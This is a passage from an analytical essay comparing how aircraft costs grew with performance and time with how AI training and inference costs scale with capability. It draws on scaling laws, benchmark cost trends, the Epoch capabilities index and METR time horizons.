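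Better planes also take longer to develop. In *Aircraft Cost Growth and Development Program Length*, Eskew compared 18 military aircraft and found that each extra million dollars of unit cost, in 1990 prices, was associated with another 1.7 months of development. Two of the planes took about three years less than expected. One had evolved from an earlier fighter, and the other had inherited engines and electronics from a canceled program. Keeping earlier work rather than discarding it also made a large difference in the calculations based on Naam's essay.

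### Costs that rise with the calendar

The most famous claim about exponential costs in aviation relates price to time rather than to performance. In 1979 Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive and former defense official, observed that the price of a US fighter had quadrupled every ten years since the Wright brothers' day. If this continued, he joked, the entire defense budget of 2054 would buy one aircraft, which the Air Force and Navy would have to share. He also argued that prices followed time more closely than they followed speed, weight or any other measure of performance.

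A price can grow exponentially with time but only linearly with performance. If performance doubles every ten years and each unit of performance costs the same, the price also doubles every ten years. Measuring how cost grows with performance therefore requires separating the effect of performance from the effect of time.

Eskew tried this with 17 fighters and attack aircraft delivered between 1950 and 1980. Augustine hadn't adjusted for inflation, which accounts for much of his growth rate. After that adjustment, and comparing the 100th plane of each type, Eskew found growth of 5% a year. He then added weight, speed and the rate of production, and obtained roughly

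cost ∝ *W*^0.71 · *V*^0.62 · *R*^−0.39 · *e*^(0.033*t*)

where *R* is the number of planes built per year and *t* is time in years. Cost is a power law in weight and speed and exponential in time, all in one equation. Doubling the speed raises the cost of building a plane by about 54%. But even at the same weight, speed and production rate, the cost grew by 3.3% a year, enough to multiply it by 2.7 over thirty years.

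That growth could reflect improvements that weight and speed don't capture. RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) lists the demand for stealth, regulations, and the demand for lighter aircraft among the main reasons. Bigger, heavier planes cost more in every equation above, but making a given plane lighter also costs money. According to *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008), a news report on the RAND study, the F-16 fighter of the 1970s had 15 subsystems, while the newer F-35 has 130.

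*Augustine's Law* (Johnstone, 2022) uses a broader measure of performance, a score that combines speed, range, payload, maneuverability, targeting, navigation and the ability to survive. The F-4B, a 1960s fighter, scores 10, and a plane that scores 20 can do the work of two F-4Bs. The table shows estimated costs for a 30,000-pound plane in 2018 dollars, and the last column divides each cost by the corresponding average score.

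| Generation of fighter | Average year of entry into service | Cost per plane (millions) | Performance score | Cost per point (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1950 | $12.0 | 3.9 | $3.1 |
| Second | 1957 | $21.2 | 9.6 | $2.2 |
| Third | 1965 | $27.4 | 13.4 | $2.0 |
| Fourth | 1977 | $50.7 | 20.2 | $2.5 |

Between the first generation and the fourth, cost rose by a factor of 4.2 and performance by a factor of 5.2. Cost per point of performance shows no upward trend, so on this scale cost is about linear in performance. Johnstone also found a close linear relation when he compared individual planes, which contradicts Augustine's claim that time explains prices better than performance does.

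This result is partly due to the scale, though. The score counts how many F-4Bs a plane can replace, so an air force has little reason to buy a new fighter whose price rises much faster than its score. Designs with exponentially rising costs might therefore never have reached production. The score also depends on a judgment about how much a better radar is worth compared with a tighter turn.

Fighter prices have since grown more slowly than Augustine's trend predicted. Johnstone calculates that the trend implied a price of $6.24 billion for a fighter in 2019, when the actual figure was about $146 million. CSIS still sees rapid growth, and cites an Air Force estimate of $300 million for a planned sixth-generation fighter. That would be roughly double the price of an F-35, but still far below Augustine's trend.

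### Why airliners stopped getting faster

In 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official air speed record, at 41 km/h. By 1939 the record was 755 km/h, a little over four doublings in 33 years. In 1976 an SR-71, an American spy plane, reached 3,530 km/h, about two more doublings in 37 years. Rocket planes have gone faster, but no crewed jet has beaten that record in the fifty years since.

Airliner speeds stopped rising earlier. The DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 330 km/h and the Boeing 707 of the late 1950s at about 900 km/h. Today's Boeing 787 also cruises at about 900 km/h.

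The running cost explains much of this. Raj gives fuel as about 38% of the cost of operating a commercial aircraft and crew as 24%. Concorde flew 2.4 times as fast as the 747 and burned four times as much fuel. If an airline's planes changed by the same ratios, then for every $100 a trip originally cost, fuel would rise from $38 to $152 and crew would fall from $24 to $10. If nothing else changed, the cost of the trip would double. For a military aircraft, fuel is only about 15% of operating costs, and the same changes would raise the total by about a quarter. Air forces therefore had much more reason to pay for speed than airlines did, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

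Boeing tested the market again in 2001, when it proposed the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner that would fly 15 to 20% faster than its rivals. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped the project the next year. It used some of the same technology in the 787, which flies at the usual speed and burns about 20% less fuel than the planes it replaced.

Design work had shifted from speed to efficiency. New airliners burn roughly half as much fuel per seat as those of the late 1960s, thanks to better engines and wings and lighter materials. They also cost more to buy. Johnstone found that list prices per pound of aircraft rose by 2.0 to 2.4% a year after inflation between 1960 and 2019. Someone who measured progress only by speed would wrongly conclude that airlines got nothing for the higher prices.

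Even a more efficient aircraft has to be worth its development cost. Aviation Week's *Does a Next-Generation Airliner Make Business Sense?* argues that the business case for the next generation of short-haul airliners doesn't currently work, and that these planes may not arrive until 2040 or later. So performance can plateau well before it reaches a physical limit, because buyers won't pay the running cost or manufacturers won't pay the design cost.

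### Birds and planes

Planes far exceed birds in both speed and payload. The common swift, one of the fastest birds in level flight, reaches about 110 km/h. Planes passed that speed by 1911, eight years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and the SR-71 flew about 30 times as fast as the swift. The gap in payload is even larger. An eagle can lift a few kilograms, while the Antonov An-225, a Soviet cargo plane, once carried about 250 tonnes.

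Planes achieved this with far more power. By the cube law, a body of the same size and shape needs 27,000 times the power to fly 30 times as fast in the same air. Muscle can't supply nearly that much. Evolution was also limited to living tissue that grows from an egg and runs on food, whereas engineers could use titanium and kerosene.

Birds and aircraft are much closer in efficiency. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flew 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days without landing. Godwits start such flights with about half their weight in fat, which holds nearly as much energy per kilogram as jet fuel. A long-range 787 takes off with about 40% of its weight in fuel and can fly about 14,000 kilometres. The two travel roughly the same distance on a similar share of their weight in fuel, although the airliner flies more than 15 times as fast.

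The albatross does better than either because it soars on the wind over the waves and hardly flaps. An airliner uses several times as much energy to move each kilogram of its weight a kilometre, and no passenger plane has come close to matching the albatross. Birds also find their own fuel and repair themselves.

Engineers greatly surpassed evolution on the qualities they cared about most, without matching its best efficiency. The same could happen with intelligence. A mind that needed a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would use 20 kilowatts, which might be affordable for valuable work.

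### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike intelligence, speed has a natural unit and a true zero, so an exponent for speed is meaningful. The fighter score depends on its designers' judgments, so it is more like a benchmark index than speed is.

The square law for drag also follows from the physics of how moving bodies push air. We know of no counterpart to drag in thinking. Signals take time and energy to cross a brain, but no one has derived from this how much more time or energy a slightly better idea must take. Aircraft show that running costs can rise steeply without rising exponentially, but we can't infer an exponent for minds from them.

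The most important difference between aircraft and AI systems is that an AI system can do some of the work on its successor. The F-16 was a better plane than the F-86, but that didn't make the F-35's designers work any faster. So if twice the performance takes 1.86 times the engineering hours, an aircraft design team of the same size needs 1.86 times as long.

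## How does the cost of running an AI system grow with its capability?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes an answer one token at a time, so the cost of running it on a task is roughly the cost per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes.

Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over seven years, the leading models became 4,000 times larger and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000 times. If nothing else had changed, a task would now take 400 million times as much computation. Better algorithms have offset part of that increase, and the tasks have also become longer, from ones that take a programmer a few seconds to ones that take a few hours.

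### The cost of a token

A dense model uses every parameter (or weight) to produce each token. For each parameter, the computer multiplies a number passing through the network by the parameter and adds the result to a running total. With these two operations per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the earlier ones, which is minor in short texts but grows as the text gets longer.

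During training, the computer also works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter for each token of training text. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. As training compute grows, developers get the best dense model by increasing *N* and *D* in about the same proportion, according to a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Under this rule, a developer with 100 times as much training compute would train a model with 10 times the parameters on 10 times as much text. Each token would then cost only 10 times as much to produce.

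Under this rule, cost per token grows as the square root of training compute. Suppose each step up in capability takes ten times the training compute. After six steps, training costs a million times as much and a token costs a thousand times as much. Both costs grow exponentially with capability, but the cost per token rises by a factor of only 3.2 per step. If training compute instead grew as the fourth power of capability, cost per token would grow as the square. Taking the square root slows the growth but doesn't change whether it is exponential or a power law.

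### Smaller and sparser models

Developers often make tokens cheaper by "overtraining" a small model on far more text than the rule recommends for its size. The table shows some ways to use 100 times as much training compute.

| How the developer spends it | Parameters | Training text | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on size and text | × 10 | × 10 | × 10 |
| Mostly on text | × 2 | × 50 | × 2 |
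| Only on text | × 1 | × 100 | × 1 |

The models in the lower rows won't be as good as the one in the top row, but a developer who expects to sell billions of answers may still prefer them.

Sparse models can grow without a proportional increase in computation because they use only some of their parameters for each token. In the usual design, called a mixture of experts, much of the network is divided into blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token needs about 100 billion operations per token, instead of the 2 trillion it would need if it used them all. The chips still have to hold all trillion parameters in memory, so sparsity reduces the hardware needed by less than it reduces the arithmetic.

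In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared dense and sparse open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Sparse models were mostly cheaper for reaching high scores, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores and seemed to stall at an error rate of about 40%. The researchers suggest that each expert has to be a certain size to be useful, and that sending tokens to the right experts adds overhead. But the sparse models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

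In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, using solutions the large model has written, including the reasoning that led to them. Epoch AI cites distillation as one reason small models keep catching up with older large ones. It also expects a limit, because a model with too few parameters probably can't work well on long, varied tasks, however developers distill it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

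A distilled model is cheap to run partly because somebody has already paid to train its teacher model. Someone who looked only at the small model would underestimate the cost of designing a system that capable.

### More tokens per task

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning leads to correct answers. With more steps, the model can check a calculation or abandon an approach that isn't working, but the user pays for every token it writes. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from their ability to use longer reasoning.

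OpenAI published a chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The chart's compute axis has no numbers, but Epoch AI estimates that accuracy rises from around 20% to around 80% as inference compute grows about a hundredfold. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so ten times the compute adds about 30 percentage points, and each 10-point gain takes about 2.2 times as much compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord calls this a disappointing logarithmic return, since steady gains in accuracy need exponentially growing compute.

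Ord compares the chart with results from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on the same problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Their curves also look straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%.

Repetition alone can make accuracy grow logarithmically with the number of attempts. If a model has a one in a hundred chance of solving a problem, it needs about a hundred attempts. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of problems that the model has a one in ten, one in a hundred and one in a thousand chance of solving. Each tenfold increase in attempts brings another group within reach, so accuracy rises by the same amount each time. The exponential cost then comes from how the difficulty of the problems is spread, and a benchmark with a different mix would give a different curve. Repetition is also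 useful only where someone can easily check which attempt is right. Ord guesses that o1 is better than brute force, but says the chart alone can't establish it.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so these curves always flatten near the top. Gundlach and colleagues avoid that ceiling by converting scores to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. They then fit a straight line between these log odds and the logarithm of price, which assumes a power law between odds and price. In their regressions, which adjust for when each price applied, ten times the price goes with about 1.8 times the odds on GPQA Diamond and 4.5 times on AIME. These figures assume that the paper uses base-10 logarithms for price, the base that makes its two sets of regressions agree. Price therefore grows roughly as the fourth power of the odds on GPQA Diamond and as the power of 1.5 on AIME.

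These regressions compare different models, so they don't isolate what a single model gains from more tokens. And as with RAND's aircraft equations, the researchers chose the power law before fitting it. But the curve's shape depends on the scale, as it did with chess ratings. The same curve can be close to exponential through the middle of the range when performance is measured in percentage points, and a power law when it is measured in odds.

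### From thousands of dollars to fifty cents

A well-known example of expensive reasoning is from December 2024, when OpenAI reported the results of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The released versions of o1 had scored between 25% and 32%. A version of o3 scored 76% at a low compute setting and 88% at a high one. At the high setting, it used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1 did at its own low setting. Forethought put the cost at about $3,000 per task, compared with $3 for an untrained person.

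The original estimate for the low setting was $20 per task, so spending 150 times as much raised the score by 12 percentage points. The odds of success rose from about 3.2 to 7.3. In April 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, raised its estimate for the low setting to $200 per task. Ord (2025) inferred that the high setting cost about $30,000 per task.

Ord expected the cost of a given result to fall by a factor of about four a year. At that rate, a fall from $3,000 to $3 would take five years. His best guess was that AI systems would beat o3's 88% at human cost in less than six years. This happened much sooner, in 2026, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That cost is less than 1/5,000 of the original estimate for o3.

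The last few points on ARC-AGI were extremely expensive in December 2024 but cheap within two years. Some of the drop in cost may be specific to this test. OpenAI had already tuned the 2024 version of o3 for ARC-AGI, and every developer has had time to prepare for such a well-known set of puzzles. Costs may fall more slowly on unfamiliar work.

### What an hour of AI work costs

A percentage score is a poor measure of how much useful work a system does for the money. Ord therefore asks what an AI agent costs per hour of human work it replaces. If an agent costs $20 to complete a task that would take a programmer two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however long the agent takes.

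When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it published a chart of how each model's time horizon grows with the money spent on tokens. Ord read the following hourly costs from the chart.

| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its cheapest | $13 where its performance levels off |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its cheapest | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |

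A human software engineer costs at least $120 an hour on the same chart, and the cost of human work grows almost linearly with the length of the task. GPT-5's cost grows much faster. A 45-minute task at $13 an hour costs about $10, while a 2-hour task at $120 an hour costs $240. The second task is 2.7 times as long and costs nearly 25 times as much, so cost grows roughly as the 3.3rd power of task length over this range. The model's time horizon eventually reaches a ceiling that more spending can't raise. Close enough to such a ceiling, cost rises faster than any exponential, as in Hutter's example of a chess score with a maximum.

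The prices in the table are also for attempts that succeed only 50% of the time. If o3 fails half of its 1.5-hour tasks and the user can spot the failures for free, each hour of successfully completed work costs $700.

Ord finds that models with longer time horizons tend to have higher hourly costs. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend would partly reflect increased spending, and practical use of AI agents would fall further behind the trend over time. However, the correlation is weak and comes from a handful of models, and Ord didn't plot the costs against release dates or fit a trend line. He also suspects that the OpenAI prices, which METR estimated from o1's, are several times too high. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, still shows that models with longer horizons tend to use more tokens, but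 the gap between OpenAI's models and the rest is smaller.

Longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore proposes attributing a gain to inference scaling only if the AI's cost has risen *as a share of the human cost*. If a new model can do an eight-hour task for eight times the cost of its predecessor doing a one-hour task, AI labor hasn't become less competitive.

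By this measure, GPT-5 relies on inference scaling when it moves from 45-minute tasks to 2-hour ones, because its cost rises from about a tenth of the human cost to the full human cost. But if its successor can do 2-hour tasks for a tenth of the human cost, that improvement came from a better model. Redwood Research's distinction doesn't refute Ord's reading of the chart, but it shows that a rising cost per task is not, by itself, evidence that AI is becoming uneconomical.

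On a scale that counts doublings of task length, even a human engineer's cost is exponential.

### The frontier and a fixed capability

Reaching a given level of AI capability has become cheaper, while running the best system has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token they could find for that model. They estimate that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because successive record holders were larger and reasoned for longer.

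Combining the two rates gives a rough idea of how steeply cost rises with capability when technology is held fixed. Suppose last year's best model cost $100 to run on a benchmark. At the low end of both ranges, matching its score now costs $20, while running this year's best model costs $300, or 15 times as much. At the high end, the two costs are $10 and $1,800, a factor of 180.

If each year's progress counts as one equal step in capability, both relationships are exponential, but their rates differ greatly. On today's market, a model one step less capable costs 15 to 180 times less. For someone who bought the best model every year, the bill would grow by a factor of only 3 to 18. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record holders and the calculation mixes estimates from different benchmarks.

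Higher spending seems to account for more of the progress in some subjects than in others. On GPQA Diamond, the most cost-efficient models improved about half as fast once the researchers held the price of running the test constant. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, record scores improved only 14% and 12% faster, respectively, than scores adjusted for price. The researchers suspect that mathematics and coding benefited more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of inference. That fits poorly with Ord's view that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer reasoning useful, but it is hard to decide between the two explanations with so few models.

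### How long does the burden last?

In February 2026 Epoch AI replied to Ord that high inference costs might not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch AI's example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

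Per-token figures can therefore be misleading in either direction. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by a factor of ten or more between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI has since pointed out that this estimate ignores reasoning models and is especially vulnerable to models tuned to benchmarks.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives a newer estimate that counts the tokens used. It tracks the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and finds that this cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that they looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at each date. They compare the result to a $50,000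 car selling for $296 two years later.

The cost hasn't fallen at a steady pace. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on the study, says that the cost fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Those rates amount to roughly a 75-fold and a 5-fold drop per year. On some tasks the cost stayed the same for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the figures for years before 2023 are extrapolations, so the summary's claim about the past five years is weaker than its claim about the past three.

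*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gets a much lower figure. Zhu combined about 21,000 posted prices with a capability scale built from many benchmarks to estimate how the price per token changed at a constant level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), a factor of 1.7. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not measurably decline in the first seven months of 2026.

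One reason for the gap is that Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, while Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score. But even in Zhu's data, the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year for one level and 2.3 for another. Zhu's index also measures the price per token, so it misses savings from using fewer tokens, like the one on FrontierMath.

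Zhu's result is also sensitive to the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions during training. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the analysis it cut the estimated decline from 53% to 30% a year. Calculating how cost grows with capability requires knowing the distances between models, which can differ between two scales even when the rankings are almost identical.

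For someone with work to get done, the price of a completed task matters more than the price of a token. Zhu tried to measure this too, but has withdrawn the result reported in an earlier version of the paper. Of the three new series, two rise and one falls, and the interval for each trend includes zero. The main difficulty is that Zhu had token counts from only one round of measurements, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Roodman's study, so Zhu can't use them to test Roodman's result.

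These studies show that capabilities get cheaper over time, though their estimates of the rate differ. If every level of capability became ten times cheaper each year, the curve of cost against capability would fall to a tenth of its height each year but keep its shape, whether exponential or quadratic, so falling prices alone don't show how cost grows with capability. In practice, the higher levels may get cheaper faster. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. If that pattern is general, the curve gets flatter over time as well as lower.

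### List prices and real costs

Most of these estimates rely on list prices, which can differ a lot from what it costs to run a model. Large customers negotiate discounts, and developers charge less for work that can wait or for text that the system has already processed. A company may also sell below cost to win customers, or well above cost while it has the best model. Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, which reflects how companies set prices more than how efficiently they run the models.

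Prices of open-weight models are a better guide to cost, because any company with suitable chips can offer these models, and competition should keep profit margins small. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year among open-weight models and 5.3 among all models. On AIME, the factors were 4.7 and 11.7. Shrinking margins may explain much of the larger gap on AIME, although closed models may also have improved faster. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the researchers attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

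Prices can also rise while the cost of computation falls. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that if demand keeps outgrowing the supply of chips, companies will charge more for access to the best models, and everyday users will move to smaller ones. The shortage would raise the price of using the best models even if they needed the same number of operations as before.

When an AI company uses its own models for research, the running cost is the other work its chips could have done, such as training the next model, rather than the list price.

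## How much more training does a more capable AI system need?

A developer can estimate how well a large model will predict text before using thousands of chips for months to train it. The developer trains a series of small models, plots their results against the computation each one used, and extends the line. Researchers call the formulas for these lines scaling laws. They serve roughly the same purpose for training runs as RAND's equations do for aircraft, but they come from controlled experiments instead of past projects.

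### Loss as a power law

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 3 if that probability was 5%, and 0 if it was 100%. Test loss is the average of these values.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens of text. When only one resource was scarce, the test loss *L* followed a power law in that resource:

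- parameters: *L* = (*N*₀/*N*)^0.076
- tokens of training text: *L* = (*D*₀/*D*)^0.095
- training compute: *L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050

Here *N*₀, *D*₀ and *C*₀ are constants that depend on details such as how the software splits text into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which lowers it by 5%. Doubling the text lowers it by 6% and doubling the compute by 3%. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. The lines stayed straight over more than six orders of magnitude, though Kaplan and colleagues expected them to flatten before the loss reached zero.

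Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that limit into the formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

The first term, *E*, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text.

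The two teams gave different advice about how to spend a larger budget. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, the rule behind the cost-per-token estimates in the previous section. They tested it by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

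The numbers they published for the formula turned out to be slightly wrong. For Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the only available data were the colored dots in one of the original charts, so they read the losses off the colors and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. The corrected formula is

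*L* = 1.817 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366

Training can remove only the part of the loss above 1.817, called the reducible loss. If a developer divides its compute optimally between parameters and text, the reducible loss falls in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.18.

### What halving the loss costs

Kaplan's exponent for compute is so small that Ord calls AI scaling "shockingly unimpressive" in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Halving the loss requires increasing compute by a factor of 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million. This matches the original chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy.

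Growth at the 20th power is still sub-exponential, because each new level multiplies the compute by less than the one before. Going from level 1 to level 2 takes a million times the compute, from level 2 to level 3 takes 3,300 times, and from level 10 to level 11 takes less than 7 times. But Ord points out that computer scientists rarely meet a power above 3 and would rarely call a problem that scales like this tractable.

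Much of the million-fold increase comes from measuring the loss from zero. With the corrected formula, halving the *reducible* loss, the part above the floor, takes 49 times the compute. No amount of compute can halve the total loss from 3 to 1.5, because 1.5 is below the floor. Starting from a total loss of 2.4, five successive reductions of 0.1 each multiply the compute by about 2.9, 3.7, 5.5, 12 and 85. The compute therefore grows faster than any exponential as total loss falls, as it does near perfect play in Hutter's chess example. Measured against reducible loss, the compute for the same runs follows a power law with an exponent of 5.6.

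Ord reads a bend in Chinchilla's chart as evidence that scaling is even worse than Kaplan's power law. A floor under the loss would produce such a bend, so the chart is weak evidence that scaling is worse than a power law with a floor. Extending the formula very far is also risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when researchers fit the formula to small training runs, its predictions for larger runs get worse as the difference in compute grows.

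### What a small fall in loss buys

A small improvement in test loss can come with a large improvement on the tasks people use language models for. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and about 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%, though these are extrapolations because both models are larger than any in the fitted data. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 percentage points better than Gopher.

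The average loss can hide large changes because most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a sum or the name of a murderer, and a new model gives the correct token a probability of 90% where the old model gave it 10%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, a difference a user would notice immediately, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.022.

GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By Kaplan's exponent, each increase should have lowered the loss by about 19%. Ord agrees that each brought a noticeable leap, but thinks anyone using 70 times the resources would hope for at least that. He also accepts that AI's effects in the world may scale much better than the loss does.

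That reply rules out the million as an estimate of what capability requires, but it doesn't provide another estimate. To get one, we need a measure of what models can do.

### Index points and hours

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Globaia, which republishes the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

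According to estimates Ord cites, training compute meanwhile grew fourfold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year, so effective compute grew about 12-fold a year. If both rates still hold, the effective compute needed grows exponentially with the index, by 19% per point. A gain of ten points takes six times as much, and the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 takes 35 times as much.

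METR's time horizon leads to a different conclusion about largely the same models, because the horizon grows exponentially. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, were about four months. If compute is a power law in task length, the exponent is the logarithm of compute's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of the horizon's.

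| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year | Exponent for effective compute (× 12 a year) | Exponent for physical compute (× 4 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | × 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 months | × 8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 89 days | × 17 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

At the four-month rate, a model that can do tasks twice as long needs about 2.3 times the effective compute, so compute grows slightly faster than task length. At the fastest rate, compute grows slightly more slowly than task length.

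GPT-4 scores 126 on the index and has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5 scores 150 and has a horizon of 214 minutes. The 24-point difference corresponds to about six doublings of task length, or four points per doubling. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before comparing it with the index, which puts the horizon on an approximately linear scale. The same two models can therefore be used to argue that the training required grows exponentially with capability as measured by the index, or roughly in proportion to capability as measured by time horizon.

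The index doesn't give a neutral way to choose between them, because its scale depends on an assumption. To place every model on one line, Epoch AI assumes that the score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as a model's capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The same kind of curve turns Elo ratings into odds of winning, so an equal step on the index multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by an equal factor. Measured against those odds, the training required follows a power law. Task length has the advantage of a natural unit and a true zero, but METR's tasks are mostly about software, and an hour of debugging may need quite different abilities from an hour of persuading a client.

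### What else changed besides compute

The factor of 3 for algorithms is uncertain. If the true factor is 2, effective compute grows eightfold a year, and at the four-month rate it grows exactly linearly with task length. The exponents are lower still in the last column of the table, which leaves out algorithms. That column describes what developers actually spent on computation, but they would have had to spend more without better algorithms.

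Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because it changed how much capability a unit of training compute adds. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best index score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's horizon 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. If total compute kept growing at its old rate, each tenfold increase added nearly twice as many index points after April 2024 as before. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year. At that pace, gaining ten index points would take 63 times as much effective compute, rather than six times as much.

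Some of the faster progress also came from longer reasoning, which uses more compute when the system runs rather than during training. Comparing the index with training compute alone therefore understates the compute needed for the gain.

Capability is getting harder to measure at the top of both scales. METR regards time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The latest models may be well past 16 hours or only just past it, so the exponents in the table can't be checked against them. On the index, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to almost half a year of progress.

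### IQ points per factor of ten

The LessWrong post that defines intelligence as the logarithm of effective compute offers a guess that a tenfold increase in effective training compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

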